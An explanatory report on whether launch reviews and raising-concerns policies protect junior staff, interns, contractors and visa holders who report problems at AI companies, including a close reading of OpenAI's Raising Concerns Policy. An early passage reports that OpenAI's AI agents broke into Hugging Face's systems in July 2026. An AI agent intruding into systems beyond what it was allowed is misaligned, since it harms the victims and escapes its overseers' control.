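# Do written safety procedures protect junior staff who raise concerns at AI companies?

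## Who is at risk when they raise a concern, and what procedures are meant to do

Companies that develop advanced AI systems have written safety rules. Some set out how staff must test a model before release. Others invite staff to report problems and forbid managers to punish them for it. There is still little evidence from AI companies on whether these rules lower the personal risk to a junior employee who says that something is wrong. Hospitals, airlines and banks have faced the same question for much longer.

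A whistleblower is someone in an organisation who reports wrongdoing or danger to a person, inside or outside the organisation, who can act on it. A reporting channel is the route the concern takes, such as a manager, a hotline, a board committee or a regulator. Retaliation is harm done to a worker for raising a concern, ranging from a poor review or a reassignment to dismissal.

Insiders matter because outsiders can see little of what AI companies do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) observes that most information about developers' practices comes from the developers, who release it by choice or because a rule requires it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group founded in Berlin to support insiders, adds in its appeal *Call on AI Companies* that the work is so technical and proprietary that only insiders can see many of the risks.

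Outsiders do catch some problems at AI companies. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of the software company Hugging Face. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by advocates for whistleblowers, points out that OpenAI disclosed the incident only after Hugging Face had announced it. Hugging Face could report the break-in because it was the victim, but when an unreleased model does badly on a test, only the people who ran the test and whoever they told know about it.

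People who raise concerns are not always senior. One ethics worker interviewed for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) said that the job of telling a team to halt a launch falls to people "often not senior enough to be making those decisions". The dissenters the public hears about usually have higher standing. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that elite researchers were leading that year's revolt at the frontier companies. It is disputed how far even their standing protects them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. They say the company punished them for speaking up or for working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information.

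### The people and what they can lose

Some workers are structurally vulnerable: their position (rank, contract, visa, minority status) exposes them to harm, whatever they have or haven't done.

A junior researcher who raises a concern can lose their job, a good reference and their unvested shares. AI companies often pay partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's own, over several years, and employees who leave early forfeit the rest. Most OpenAI staff work at will, meaning that the company can dismiss them without showing cause, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that dismissal could cost them lucrative future payouts. OpenAI also used to require departing staff to sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company, if they wanted to keep the shares that had already vested. That rule became public in May 2024, and The Information reports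 that the company has since removed it. Losing a reference is a greater risk for someone in a first job, who has to rely mostly on what their manager will say, than for a researcher who can point to ten years of published work.

Interns have little pay to lose, but they depend even more on one manager's opinion because an internship is largely a trial for a permanent job. That manager may not even know them well. For example, a doctoral student in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* had three bosses in three months.

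Contractors can lose their work without being dismissed. The company can let the contract run out or ask the supplier to send someone else, which leaves the contractor with no dismissal to contest. Their legal protection is also less certain, because most existing private-sector whistleblower protections apply to employees. Bommasani and colleagues call the position of contractors a central question for AI law. They weigh the stronger accountability that would come from covering contractors against the cost to developers of extra reporting channels and legal arrangements.

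A foreign worker in the United States who loses their job can also lose the right to stay. *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (Shen, 2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, describes the existing rule. Workers on the H-1B visa and seven other visa types can keep their lawful status for up to 60 consecutive days after the job ends, or until their authorised stay runs out if that comes sooner. They get this grace period once per authorised period, and it does not itself permit them to work. The Department of Homeland Security may shorten it in a particular case, although the immigration agency has rarely done so, according to *DHS Strikes Again* (2026), a note by the law firm Seyfarth.

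In September 2026 the department proposed to abolish the grace period and require visa holders to leave as soon as their employment ended, but the plan still faced two months of public comment, according to Reuters' *Trump administration proposes ending H-1B grace period after job loss* (2026). Seyfarth expects that the change would also disrupt dependent family members' stays and could delay or endanger applications for permanent residence. According to Brown Immigration Law's *Impact of Employment Termination on Nonimmigrant Status*, recent graduates working on a student visa can be unemployed for a total of 90 days during their first year of work permission, or 150 days over three years if they qualify for the extension open to science and engineering graduates. A slow search for a first job uses up some of those days, leaving fewer if they later lose that job.

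The 60-day period in these immigration rules starts whatever reason the employer gives for a dismissal, and few disputes over a dismissal end that quickly. The rules therefore matter to staff who are dismissed after raising a concern, even though none of them deals with whistleblowing.

The evidence is mixed on whether the pressure falls harder on marginalised staff. Many of the interviewees in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* thought that it does. Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners for *Who Speaks for Ethics?* and found something closer to the opposite. Among the 123 who saw ethical issues in their employer's software, women were more likely than men to feel that their opinions on those issues counted, and Black respondents were more likely than White ones. Women were also more likely to take their views to higher-level colleagues.

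This is hard to interpret because the sample leaned heavily towards white men from the Global North and Black women from the Global South, which makes the effects of race, sex and country almost impossible to separate. The survey also did not come from AI laboratories, and its questions were about having a say rather than what happens to a person afterwards. Minority status is a plausible source of extra risk at an AI company, but neither study measures the size of that risk.

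Anyone in these groups can face legal costs, which start before a report is made because a careful person takes legal advice first. AIWI directs insiders to organisations that offer grants and free legal help, which is useful to those who learn about these organisations in time.

### Two kinds of procedure

A review procedure is a required check of a product or model before work goes on, such as an impact assessment or a launch review. Frontier safety frameworks, in which developers publish their rules for testing their most capable models and choosing safeguards for them, are largely review procedures. A raising-concerns policy instead covers the person who objects, with written rules on how staff may report a problem, who handles the report and what protects the reporter. OpenAI (2026) published its version in January and described it as protecting employees' right to raise issues about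 AI safety, the law or company policy.

Reviewing a model before release and protecting staff who raise concerns are different tasks, though companies tend to present both as parts of one commitment to safety. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) suggest that such a board could oversee model releases and, as a separate job, act as a contact point for whistleblowers. They illustrate the need for a contact point with a hypothetical engineer who finds a severe safety flaw. The research lead wants to release the model anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Even an excellent launch review would not help the engineer if the research lead decided what the reviewers saw.

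A company can also have the opposite problem, with a generous policy on raising concerns but no launch review. An engineer there could object safely, but the release could still go ahead on schedule because no rule requires anyone to settle the objection first. Either kind of procedure can also exist mainly on paper. Researchers who study organisations call this decoupling, meaning a gap between formal policy and daily practice, or between that practice and its intended result.

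An employee who reports that the company skipped its own safety review may have no legal protection from retaliation. The law protects some reports, known as protected disclosures, based on their content, their recipient and the reporter's reasonable belief. But many statutes protect only reports of law-breaking, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy may break no law. Where no broader statute applies, the employee has only the company's raising-concerns policy to rely on.

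### What a report costs the person who makes it

A simple sum shows where a protection could help:

expected personal cost = chance of being identified × chance of retaliation if identified × size of the loss × share of the loss that no remedy makes good

The numbers in this example are invented. An employee thinks there is an 80% chance that the company will work out who made the report, and a 30% chance of retaliation if it does. Retaliation would cost the employee $200,000 in pay, shares and fees, of which they expect to recover 25% and lose 75%. The expected cost is 0.8 × 0.3 × $200,000 × 0.75 = $36,000.

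Halving the chance of identification would also halve the cost to the employee, to $18,000. Because the four factors multiply, halving any one of them has the same effect, and halving two brings the cost down to $9,000. A confidential reporting channel can reduce the first factor, and a ban on retaliation can reduce the second if somebody enforces it. Letting people keep their shares when they leave would reduce the third, and compensation reduces the fourth. In the example, the cost would be $48,000 without the remedy that recovers a quarter of the loss, so that remedy is worth $12,000 to the employee, less than good anonymity would have been.

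The factors partly depend on each other. Someone who reports anonymously and then loses the job may find it harder to prove that the employer knew about the report, so lowering the first factor can raise the last. The sum also leaves out any good the report does for other people and any harm the employee suffers by keeping quiet.

Actual retaliation rates for AI companies are not available. AIWI found more than 70 whistleblowing cases related to AI safety or major technology companies and had published 22 of them by March 2026. Some ended tolerably. Shane Jones, for example, raised concerns about an image generator at Microsoft and still works there. These cases can't be used to estimate a retaliation rate, because the collection is unlikely to include concerns that a manager settled quietly or interns who quietly got no job offer. People decide whether to raise a concern based on the risk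 they perceive, and Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* cites anonymous surveys in which AI employees say they fear retaliation.

The same $36,000 average loss matters more to some people than to others. It comes from a 76% chance of losing nothing and a 24% chance of losing $150,000 for good. If each doubling of wealth is worth the same to its owner, as economists often assume, someone with $2 million would pay about $37,000 to be rid of the risk, hardly more than its average cost. Someone with $200,000 would pay about $57,000, more than a quarter of everything they have. For someone with $20,000, the calculation breaks down because the loss is larger than their savings, so they would have to go into debt or take the first job on offer. *It's about power*, by Widder, Zhen and colleagues, found the same constraint in practice, with personal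 precarity limiting what software engineers could do about their ethical concerns.

The formula also counts money as recovered when it arrives after two years of litigation, but the employee cannot use it to pay rent in the meantime.

An 80% chance of identification may be realistic even at a company with an anonymous hotline, because the hotline can remove the reporter's name but not the content of the report. If five people saw the test result, the manager has a one in five chance of guessing who reported it before asking any questions. If the manager can rule out two who argued for the launch and a third who was on leave, the chance rises to one in two. A manager who guesses wrong may punish a colleague who didn't report anything.

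Many people who raise concerns have also revealed their identity before they use a hotline. In most of AIWI's named cases, the person first raised the matter internally, and *Call on AI Companies* cites data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme showing that three-quarters of award recipients first tried to deal with the problem inside their organisations. For someone who has already argued the point in a team meeting, the chance of identification is close to 1, and the cost in the example rises to $45,000. Electronic records further reduce the number of people who could have made a report. According to AIWI, which relied on public reports and did not contact the companies, OpenAI built a tool that used internal Slack messages and email to work out which employees had access to leaked information.

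### What a written protection has to achieve

For a raising-concerns policy to lower these costs for a particular person, five conditions have to hold.

1. It covers the person. An intern, or a contractor on a supplier's payroll, should be able to find themselves in the definition of who may report. The subject has to be covered too, including dangers that break no law.

2. The person knows about it and trusts it. Schuett and colleagues make this a precondition for any ethics board that wants to receive reports. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* endorses the same standard for the law, that whistleblowing systems be "universally known and psychologically easy to use".

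3. Someone independent handles the report. Transformer criticises OpenAI on this point, since its reporting channels run through the legal team, and the same lawyers would have to answer for the company if the matter became a dispute.

4. Someone notices retaliation and stops it. A dismissal is hard to miss. A lukewarm review six months later, or a transfer to a project that nobody cares about, has an innocent explanation ready, and only a person who keeps watching after the report is closed will see the pattern.

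5. Someone repairs the losses. The usual legal remedy, as LawAI describes it, is a lawsuit or a complaint to a government agency, which may end in money or in the return of the job. Getting the job back is worth a good deal to an employee who has managed to wait for it, and much less to one who had to leave the country in the meantime.

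## Review procedures that do not depend on one person's courage

A policy on raising concerns helps only after someone has decided to speak. A review procedure can make that decision unnecessary. Suppose every product has to pass an assessment before launch, and the form includes a question about whether the system works worse for some groups of users. Someone on the team then has to answer that question as part of the job, so a junior engineer who has noticed such a problem doesn't have to interrupt a launch meeting to bring it up.

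Without such a question, the company depends on people volunteering their concerns, and few may do so. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a 2024 survey in which more than half of 421 developers said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. IT Brew also reports that most engineers admit they would ignore the problem if they were in a compromising position at work.

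Suppose five people have seen a worrying test result, and each has a 10% chance of raising it unprompted, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one speaks up is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If each expects a colleague to do it, and their individual chances fall to 5%, the chance that anyone speaks up drops to 23%. A required question to the person who ran the test avoids this problem. It relies on an honest answer, which is probably easier to get because the person can no longer just keep quiet and would have to write something false under their own name.

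A review's design determines how much of the burden it takes off the individual. If the review is optional, someone has to ask for it, and that person is about as exposed as if they had complained. If it comes late, a bad answer delays the team's launch, and everyone knows who gave it. If the reviewers can only give advice, a product manager can ignore it, and some employee then has to decide whether to go over the manager's head. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* cites a survey of people who audit algorithms, in which 80% had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

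Reviewers also have to send products back now and then, so that a bad answer on the form is an ordinary event, as it would be if they returned one product in five. If they have approved the last two hundred products, an engineer whose answer would stop the next one stands out almost as much as someone who objected without a form.

### What ethics workers described in 2022

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, by Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and Riitta Katila of Stanford University and Andrew Smart of Google Research, was one of the first studies of how technology companies put their ethics commitments into practice. It describes the field in 2022, before the leading AI companies had published frontier safety frameworks. The team contacted more than 150 people and got 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics workers at companies with about 6,000 to hundreds of thousands of staff. They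 also observed about 40 hours of talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics.

Many of the people who declined to be interviewed cited confidentiality agreements, advice from company lawyers or worries about privacy. Four of those who accepted would not let the researchers record them. It is hard to know which way this biases the results, because the people who refused may have had the worst experiences or may just have worked for companies with stricter lawyers. The interviews show what people felt and feared but can't measure how often anyone suffered retaliation.

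The ethics workers said that colleagues on product teams mostly agreed with their aims and offered to help, but the ethics workers lacked authority. An interviewee whom the study calls Morgan (all the names are pseudonyms) said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team when it stood in the way of a launch. Product managers controlled the time and money needed for a fairness evaluation or a new dataset, and company leaders set launch dates with investors in mind. Sam, who had since moved to a non-profit, remembered no antagonism, "more just this pressure to get this thing out".

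Teams often came to the ethics workers only after the model was trained, so any serious suggestion set off a scramble. Gabriel, a philosopher by background, thought most of the resulting anger would go away if teams came earlier. Some teams never came at all. Siva, a director at a large company, had felt no need to consult its fairness team, because each team had its own standards and the company reviewed its launches against launch metrics. That review apparently did not lead his teams to the fairness experts. He said ethical problems rarely surfaced, although academics had publicly criticised his company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

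The ethics workers' second difficulty was that companies judged teams by numbers such as revenue and monthly users, and harm is hard to express in those terms. James, a doctoral student on an internship, had to measure whether it was worth slowing down parts of a platform to make its AI products more responsible. To persuade anyone, he would have had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the platform alone. He saw no such concrete evidence during his time there, and without it the company's default was to carry on. An intern is poorly placed to meet that burden of proof. Similarly, engineers who received tools for measuring fairness complained that when they asked whether they had to score 80% or 85%, often nobody could tell them.

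The ethics workers had little formal power, so they relied on people they knew. Dave, who worked in Trust and Safety, used to find out who had the most influence on a team and make sure that person was in the room when he presented his results. This can work well until the company reorganises and that person moves elsewhere. Reorganisations were frequent (James was the intern with three bosses in three months), and each one could break connections that had taken a long time to build.

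These conditions left individuals to bear the risk of raising concerns. Sam found it risky to call loudly for more caution because "it was not built into the process". Promotions depended on meeting launch dates and improving the metrics, so a person who delayed a product could damage their own prospects and those of their colleagues. Several interviewees mentioned the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, whose departure from Google had made headlines, as a sign of what people from marginalised backgrounds risk in this work.

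Dave had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He realised that if a problem surfaced close to a launch, he would be the one to see it and would "basically need to be the whistle-blower", with no protection. He left. He also said that people in this position are often too junior to decide. The company lost the person most likely to notice the next problem, but his departure would not appear in any count of retaliation cases because nobody had retaliated against him.

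A compulsory review might not have kept Dave, but it would have let him record the problem and pass the decision to a committee whose members had the seniority to delay a launch and the duty to decide. He would still have had to deliver bad news, but he wouldn't have had to choose between staying silent and becoming a whistleblower.

### Reviews that exist on paper

Ali and her co-authors use decoupling to explain why a company can introduce a review and change very little. The idea goes back to a 1977 article by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued that organisations adopt formal structures partly to appear legitimate to outsiders, while daily work continues out of managers' sight. A head teacher may announce a new teaching policy, for example, but is rarely in the classroom to see whether anyone follows it. In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished this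 from a second form of decoupling, a gap between means and ends, in which people follow the policy without achieving its purpose.

AI companies offer examples of both. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. "Responsible AI" is the industry's name for work on the fairness, transparency, privacy and safety of AI systems. In regulated fields such as finance, hiring and health care, the studies found organisations that formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it, and the testing remained improvised. In another study in the review, practitioners applied every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then used the ones they had picked to argue that their model was fair.

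Bromley and Powell thought that the gap between means and ends was becoming more common. When outsiders can see whether a company follows its own policy, ignoring it looks like a moral failure, so companies follow it. Outsiders find it much harder to see whether the policy achieves anything, especially when the result is difficult to measure. Ali and her co-authors consider AI ethics a likely case of this gap. They also found signs that companies kept ethics work separate from their main business. They asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but these managers had power over launches.

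A badly done review may be worse for a junior employee than no review at all. If the team skipped a required test, the employee can point to the rule and the missing document, and anyone can check. If the team ran the test badly and a manager signed the form, the employee has to argue that colleagues' finished work is worthless. That argument is harder to make and more personal, and the manager can answer that the product has already passed review.

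Outsiders may draw the same conclusion from the paperwork. Deng and her co-authors cite legal scholarship on American employers that set up personnel procedures in response to anti-discrimination law. Courts could treat the procedures as evidence that a company had taken proper care, even if its practices had not changed. Deng and her co-authors call this "symbolic compliance" and think something similar may already be emerging in responsible AI.

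### The case for compulsory review

A small minority of the people interviewed for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* worked under a stronger procedure. Their companies had begun to require an impact assessment, a written examination of whom a product could affect and how, at the start of development. If the assessment showed a "sensitive use", the product needed a committee's review and approval. Interviewees with this arrangement usually liked it. One reason they gave was that it would "catch things that might have otherwise gone through the net" while many staff still had little training in AI ethics.

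Interviewees without such a procedure often pointed to privacy and security, where their companies already had formal checks. The comparison is fair because those checks also slow launches, and companies accept them. Formal checks reduce the need for committed individuals but do not remove it. Earlier research cited in the study found that privacy and security work still relies on such people within software teams.

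*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) gives the best account of how a check changes the position of the person who objects. The researchers worked with 48 practitioners at 12 technology companies, through interviews and then workshops, to write a fairness checklist covering a system's life from first idea to later updates. One participant described the situation without a checklist: "There's no checkpoint where someone's supposed to say something". The participant said the only way to raise a problem was to be an "annoying squeaky wheel", and was already one about too many things. Another had heard a panel of senior employees tell a room full of junior designers to do the ethical thing and not to worry about their careers, and remarked that this was easy for senior people to say.

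Participants hoped that a checklist would let people raise problems without being seen as troublemakers. Several compared it to the "big red button" in software security, which lets someone halt a release. Their strongest evidence came from accessibility, the work of making software usable for people with disabilities. One participant recalled that for a while teams would not hold back a product over accessibility problems, and that later they "definitely" did. Once the checks existed, it no longer mattered if only one person asked for a problem to be reviewed. That is close to the benefit a review should bring a junior employee. But this is one person's recollection, and accessibility is easier to check than fairness or safety because many of its requirements are concrete.

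There is some evidence from hospitals that such procedures help. Research cited by Madaio and colleagues found that after hospitals introduced surgical checklists, nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns and surgeons were more likely to listen. The difference in rank between a nurse and a surgeon is at least as great as that between a junior engineer and a research lead. But a surgical team goes through its checklist together in one room, and the items are mostly simple actions that everybody agrees on. In an AI review, people can disagree about the answers, and weeks may pass between the review and the launch. Madaio and colleagues therefore thought structural engineering was a better model, because its checklists are meant to ensure that the right people have met and discussed the risks. There is little research on how well those checklists work.

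Practitioners had asked for compulsory reviews even earlier. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews from late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations. Eleven of them did their responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs. Some volunteers investigated possible bias in models already on their way to release, at some risk to their careers. In several cases, the company set up a full-time team only after seeing their findings. Several practitioners said that colleagues listened to their concerns because of their seniority, while a data scientist who volunteered saw ethical problems but struggled to get managers and the responsible AI team to talk to each other.

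When asked to describe a better future, most interviewees imagined companies requiring a review and a report before releasing new features. At a later workshop the researchers held at a machine learning conference, several groups went further and recommended a veto that nobody could overrule. They wanted people at many levels to have it, from individual employees, with whistleblower protections, to oversight committees and board members. Few companies would give every employee the power to end a product. A milder version would let anyone pause a launch until a named, sufficiently senior executive had decided in writing whether to proceed.

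A formal right to refuse work can help in a similar way. Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers in 2022 and interviewed 21 of them. Some had asked to move off a project they considered unethical, and they generally felt they needed seniority to do so. But one respondent's company had a policy that nobody had to work on software for military use. Under such a rule, a new graduate can make the same request as a veteran, and the manager has no reason to treat it as a challenge. The project still goes ahead, with somebody else doing the work.

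### What a review cannot settle

Some practitioners who helped write the fairness checklist feared that teams would complete the items superficially and consider the matter closed, as had happened with security checklists. Another pointed out that companies reward product managers for looking as if they have done the right thing.

The history of aviation gives some reason for concern. Pilots had checklists long before the 1980s, but they skipped items or bundled them together when they thought other checks already covered them. A series of airline crashes in that decade led researchers to study why. They found problems with the checklists themselves, but also that aircraft manufacturers had often written them and airlines seldom adapted them to the way their own crews worked.

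To discourage box-ticking, Madaio and his co-authors left numerical targets out of their checklist and told teams to "scrutinize" their plans and define their own criteria for fairness. This makes it harder for junior staff to object. A reviewer who can point to a required score of 85% and a result of 79% doesn't have to defend a personal opinion. Without the number, the reviewer has to say that in their judgement the product isn't good enough, and a higher-ranking product manager may well disagree. One participant warned that teams can game a number, but without one they can wear down a junior reviewer. It might work better to set fixed limits where experts agree on them and have senior staff discuss the cases where they don't.

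Relying on numbers also favours some kinds of concern over others. Widder (2024) argues in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* that practices such as model cards (standard documents describing a model) make measurable evidence look like the only legitimate kind. Concerns that come from personal experience then count for less, and an employee who recognises a harm because it has happened to them may find no place on the form to report it.

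Another weakness is how companies decide which products need a review. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) began as an effort to improve the templates, checklists and audits at one technology organisation, but found that the more pressing problem was that practitioners felt little connection to these tools and resisted using them. If developers can avoid a compulsory review by deciding, as in the title, that responsible AI ("RAI") does not apply to their model, the review is in effect optional, and a colleague who disagrees has to say so without any help from the procedure.

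Even a review that finds a problem needs someone with the power to fix it. One engineer in the study by Widder and colleagues worked on software that decided whether properties were eligible for insurance. The client wanted it to round down map coordinates, which the engineer expected would wrongly deny some people cover. He proposed returning "maybe" for properties close to a boundary, so that someone could check them. The client told him she didn't care. His manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work, and he resigned.

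The same engineer had a very different experience when he found an error in simulations used for construction cranes. After several prominent crane accidents, everyone wanted the simulations to be right, and his report led to a large investigation that traced the error to a data entry mistake. He had identified and explained a problem in both cases, but the crane report served the company's interests, while the insurance report threatened a client relationship. An impact assessment would have put the insurance problem on record, but it would have helped him only if the reviewers had been willing to upset the client.

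In another case, an engineer refused to do a rushed update to hospital software because he believed it would put patients at risk. He told his manager to write him up or fire him, and the company reconsidered whether it needed the update. The outcome was good, but it depended on the engineer being prepared to lose his job.

These accounts come from volunteers who had a story to tell, and only one of the 21 interviewees worked for a large technology company at the time. Many were contractors or worked for firms outside the technology industry, and researchers at an AI company may have more bargaining power than they did. Still, the pattern probably carries over to AI companies, because a concern becomes harder to resolve the more of the business it calls into question. A launch review can deal with a faulty feature, but it is much less help to an employee who thinks the company should not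 build the product at all, since the review usually begins after senior people have decided to build it. Some of the groups at Rakova's workshop saw this difficulty and wanted every review to start by asking whether an AI system was appropriate.

### What has changed since 2022

Companies' review procedures have become more formal. The studies from before 2023 that Deng and colleagues reviewed mostly describe improvised work by individual advocates. Later ones report specialised jobs, compulsory checklists, internal audits and oversight boards, and at some companies the quality of a person's documentation now counts in their performance assessment. One researcher interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they felt that people around them had begun to treat AI ethics as important. Practitioners rarely used fairness checklists in 2020, but some teams used them routinely by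 2024, when *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, examined how teams adapted one to their own products. The minority with compulsory reviews in 2022 has therefore probably grown.

People who work on responsible AI have gained less than this suggests. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. The papers date from 2019 onwards, and several may describe the same few companies, but studies from 2024 and 2025 still report the problem. Teams are short of staff, deadlines allow only superficial evaluation, and company leaders often resist requests for a delay. Some specialised jobs are insecure. Review boards remain fairly rare, and those that exist often lack clear authority or a fixed place in product development. Start-ups offer even less, since many are struggling to survive and have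 no dedicated team.

*Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (2023) describes fairness workers who lacked support for their work and "piggybacked" on established initiatives that had it. This is a sensible tactic for junior staff, because a fairness question raised inside an existing review looks routine. The study recommends it only as a starting point, because it may produce work that is mainly for show and leave the company's priorities unchanged.

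The 2026 review has nine authors, five of whom work at Microsoft Research, so they have a close view of the industry but not an entirely independent one. The kind of research available is a bigger limitation. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews can show why a procedure fails and whether people like it. To find out whether compulsory review lowers the risk to a junior employee who objects, researchers would have to follow what happens to people in similar teams with and without it.

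Most of the studies also concern older kinds of AI that make predictions or sort cases, and few cover the companies that build the most capable models. Deng and colleagues call for research at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where they expect that the speed and the stakes may create different pressures. The pressure to launch that Sam described in 2022 is unlikely to be weaker at these companies. Some frontier safety frameworks have clauses on speaking up. Frameworks could also give staff a clearer basis for raising concerns than a general fairness review does if they tie specific test results to specific safeguards. A tester could then report that a model had crossed a published limit without having to argue about where the limit should be.

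These procedures leave out some of the people with the least power. Data annotators, who label the examples a model learns from, often work for outside suppliers under tight deadlines. The studies in the review repeatedly found that annotators had few ways to object to labelling instructions that could build bias into a model, and that their observations rarely reached decision-makers. Deng and her co-authors suggest that companies give annotators protected channels for raising concerns.

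## What AI companies' raising-concerns policies promise

If a review misses or overrules an employee's concern, the employee can still turn to the company's raising-concerns policy. No frontier AI company had published such a policy before October 2024. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* recounts how that changed. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking AI companies to set up anonymous ways of reporting risks, among other things. OpenAI pointed to a hotline it had opened that April, and it published its policy in October.

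In January, OpenAI replaced that three-page first version with its 13-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The new policy is the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). It is therefore the fullest public example of what an AI company promises junior employees in writing.

### Who can report, and what

OpenAI's policy explicitly covers interns, as well as employees, agents, the "extended workforce" and anyone else who provides services to the company. Its definition of who is covered leaves out former staff, such as an intern who has gone back to university, but another clause bans retaliation against "anyone" who raises a concern in good faith. An appendix for the European Union adds former employees, job applicants and trainees where EU law requires it.

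OpenAI's policy promises contractors less than it promises employees. A footnote in the section on misconduct directs the extended workforce to report first to their own employer, unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. That employer then knows who raised the concern and has an interest in keeping OpenAI as a customer. This raises the chance of identification, the first factor in the cost formula.

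OpenAI defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that its products, models or services could put customers, other people or society at risk of harm. The concern doesn't have to involve a broken law. Examples include biased or misleading outputs, gaps in testing or launch processes, and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's frontier safety framework. The definition therefore covers an employee who reports that the company skipped its own safety review, even though they may have no statute to rely on.

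The standard of proof is also low. The employee needs only a reasonable belief that a safety concern "needs to be further addressed", and loses protection only if they know the report is false or misleading. This helps junior staff, who may have seen one alarming test result and none of the discussion around it. It can also lower the second factor, the chance of retaliation, by removing an excuse for punishing someone who turns out to be wrong.

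Other passages may make the same person hesitate. OpenAI wants staff to escalate safety concerns that discussion has failed to resolve, but it asks those who disagree with a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. If they did, the company holds that disagreement alone doesn't mean something has gone wrong. Some such test is sensible because researchers disagree all the time, but a junior employee who wasn't in the meeting can't apply it.

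### What the promise of anonymity is worth

OpenAI staff can report misconduct to their manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, the security investigators or a hotline called the Integrity Line. They can raise a safety concern with Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. OpenAI says it cannot see metadata that would identify the sender of an anonymous report, and that it can send questions back through the line without learning who the person is.

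These promises help most when an employee has not yet told anyone about a concern. But OpenAI encourages staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary research and launch discussions first, because evaluating those concerns takes a lot of context. Employees who do so lose much of the hotline's benefit.

An anonymous reporter also has to decide how much to reveal. OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a misconduct report that is too vague, but each added detail narrows down who could have written it. The two-way line helps because the reporter can start with very little and add only what the investigators need.

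Employees who give their names rely on OpenAI's promise to share information only with people who strictly need to know it, and OpenAI decides who those people are. In the EU, the company must also get the reporter's explicit consent before disclosing their identity, or anything that could reveal it, to anyone beyond authorised staff, unless the law requires disclosure. This would help someone who was one of only five people to see a test result, since mentioning the result could identify them. As AIWI points out, the consent rule appears only in the EU appendix, so an intern in San Francisco can't count on it.

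### Who investigates

OpenAI's 2024 policy gave its legal team control of reports, which AIWI criticised as a conflict of interest. The January revision partly addresses this by making the Compliance team responsible for running the hotline and coordinating reviews. Legal staff can still receive reports, and AIWI considers it unclear how independent Compliance is of the lawyers, HR and executives.

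OpenAI's process depends on the type of report. For misconduct, which includes fraud, harassment and intentional breaches of AI policies, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and promises an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances. An investigator collects documents, interviews those involved and tries to establish whether anyone broke a law or a policy.

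When someone raises a safety concern at OpenAI, Compliance consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can then close the matter or pass it to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation, and the company sets no deadlines for it.

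Suppose a junior researcher reports that the tests before a launch were inadequate, and Compliance finds that a vice-president knew about the gaps and went ahead anyway. The process has worked by the policy's own standard. The report may have been useful, since the vice-president can no longer deny knowing about the gaps. But the researcher has taken a personal risk, and the launch has not changed.

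OpenAI's policy offers least to staff whose complaint is about a senior leader. The company promises to check for conflicts of interest before assigning a misconduct report, and it may notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious. But the policy does not list the board among the places where staff can take a concern, so a complaint about the chief executive reaches the directors only if someone inside the company passes it on. AIWI found no separate route for complaints about leaders and no right of appeal. For these complaints, the clause that lets staff go to a regulator, the police or Congress without telling OpenAI first may be more useful.

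### What counts as retaliation

OpenAI bans any adverse action against someone for raising a concern. It lists obvious examples, such as demoting the person or trying to dismiss them, and subtler ones, such as a pattern of isolating them. Employees who retaliate may face discipline, up to dismissal.

The definition has an exception for "honest feedback or performance management". A company needs such an exception because otherwise anyone expecting a poor review could block it by filing a report. But the employer decides which feedback is honest. An intern who reports a problem and then gets no job offer would have to show both that the missing offer was an adverse action and that it had nothing to do with performance.

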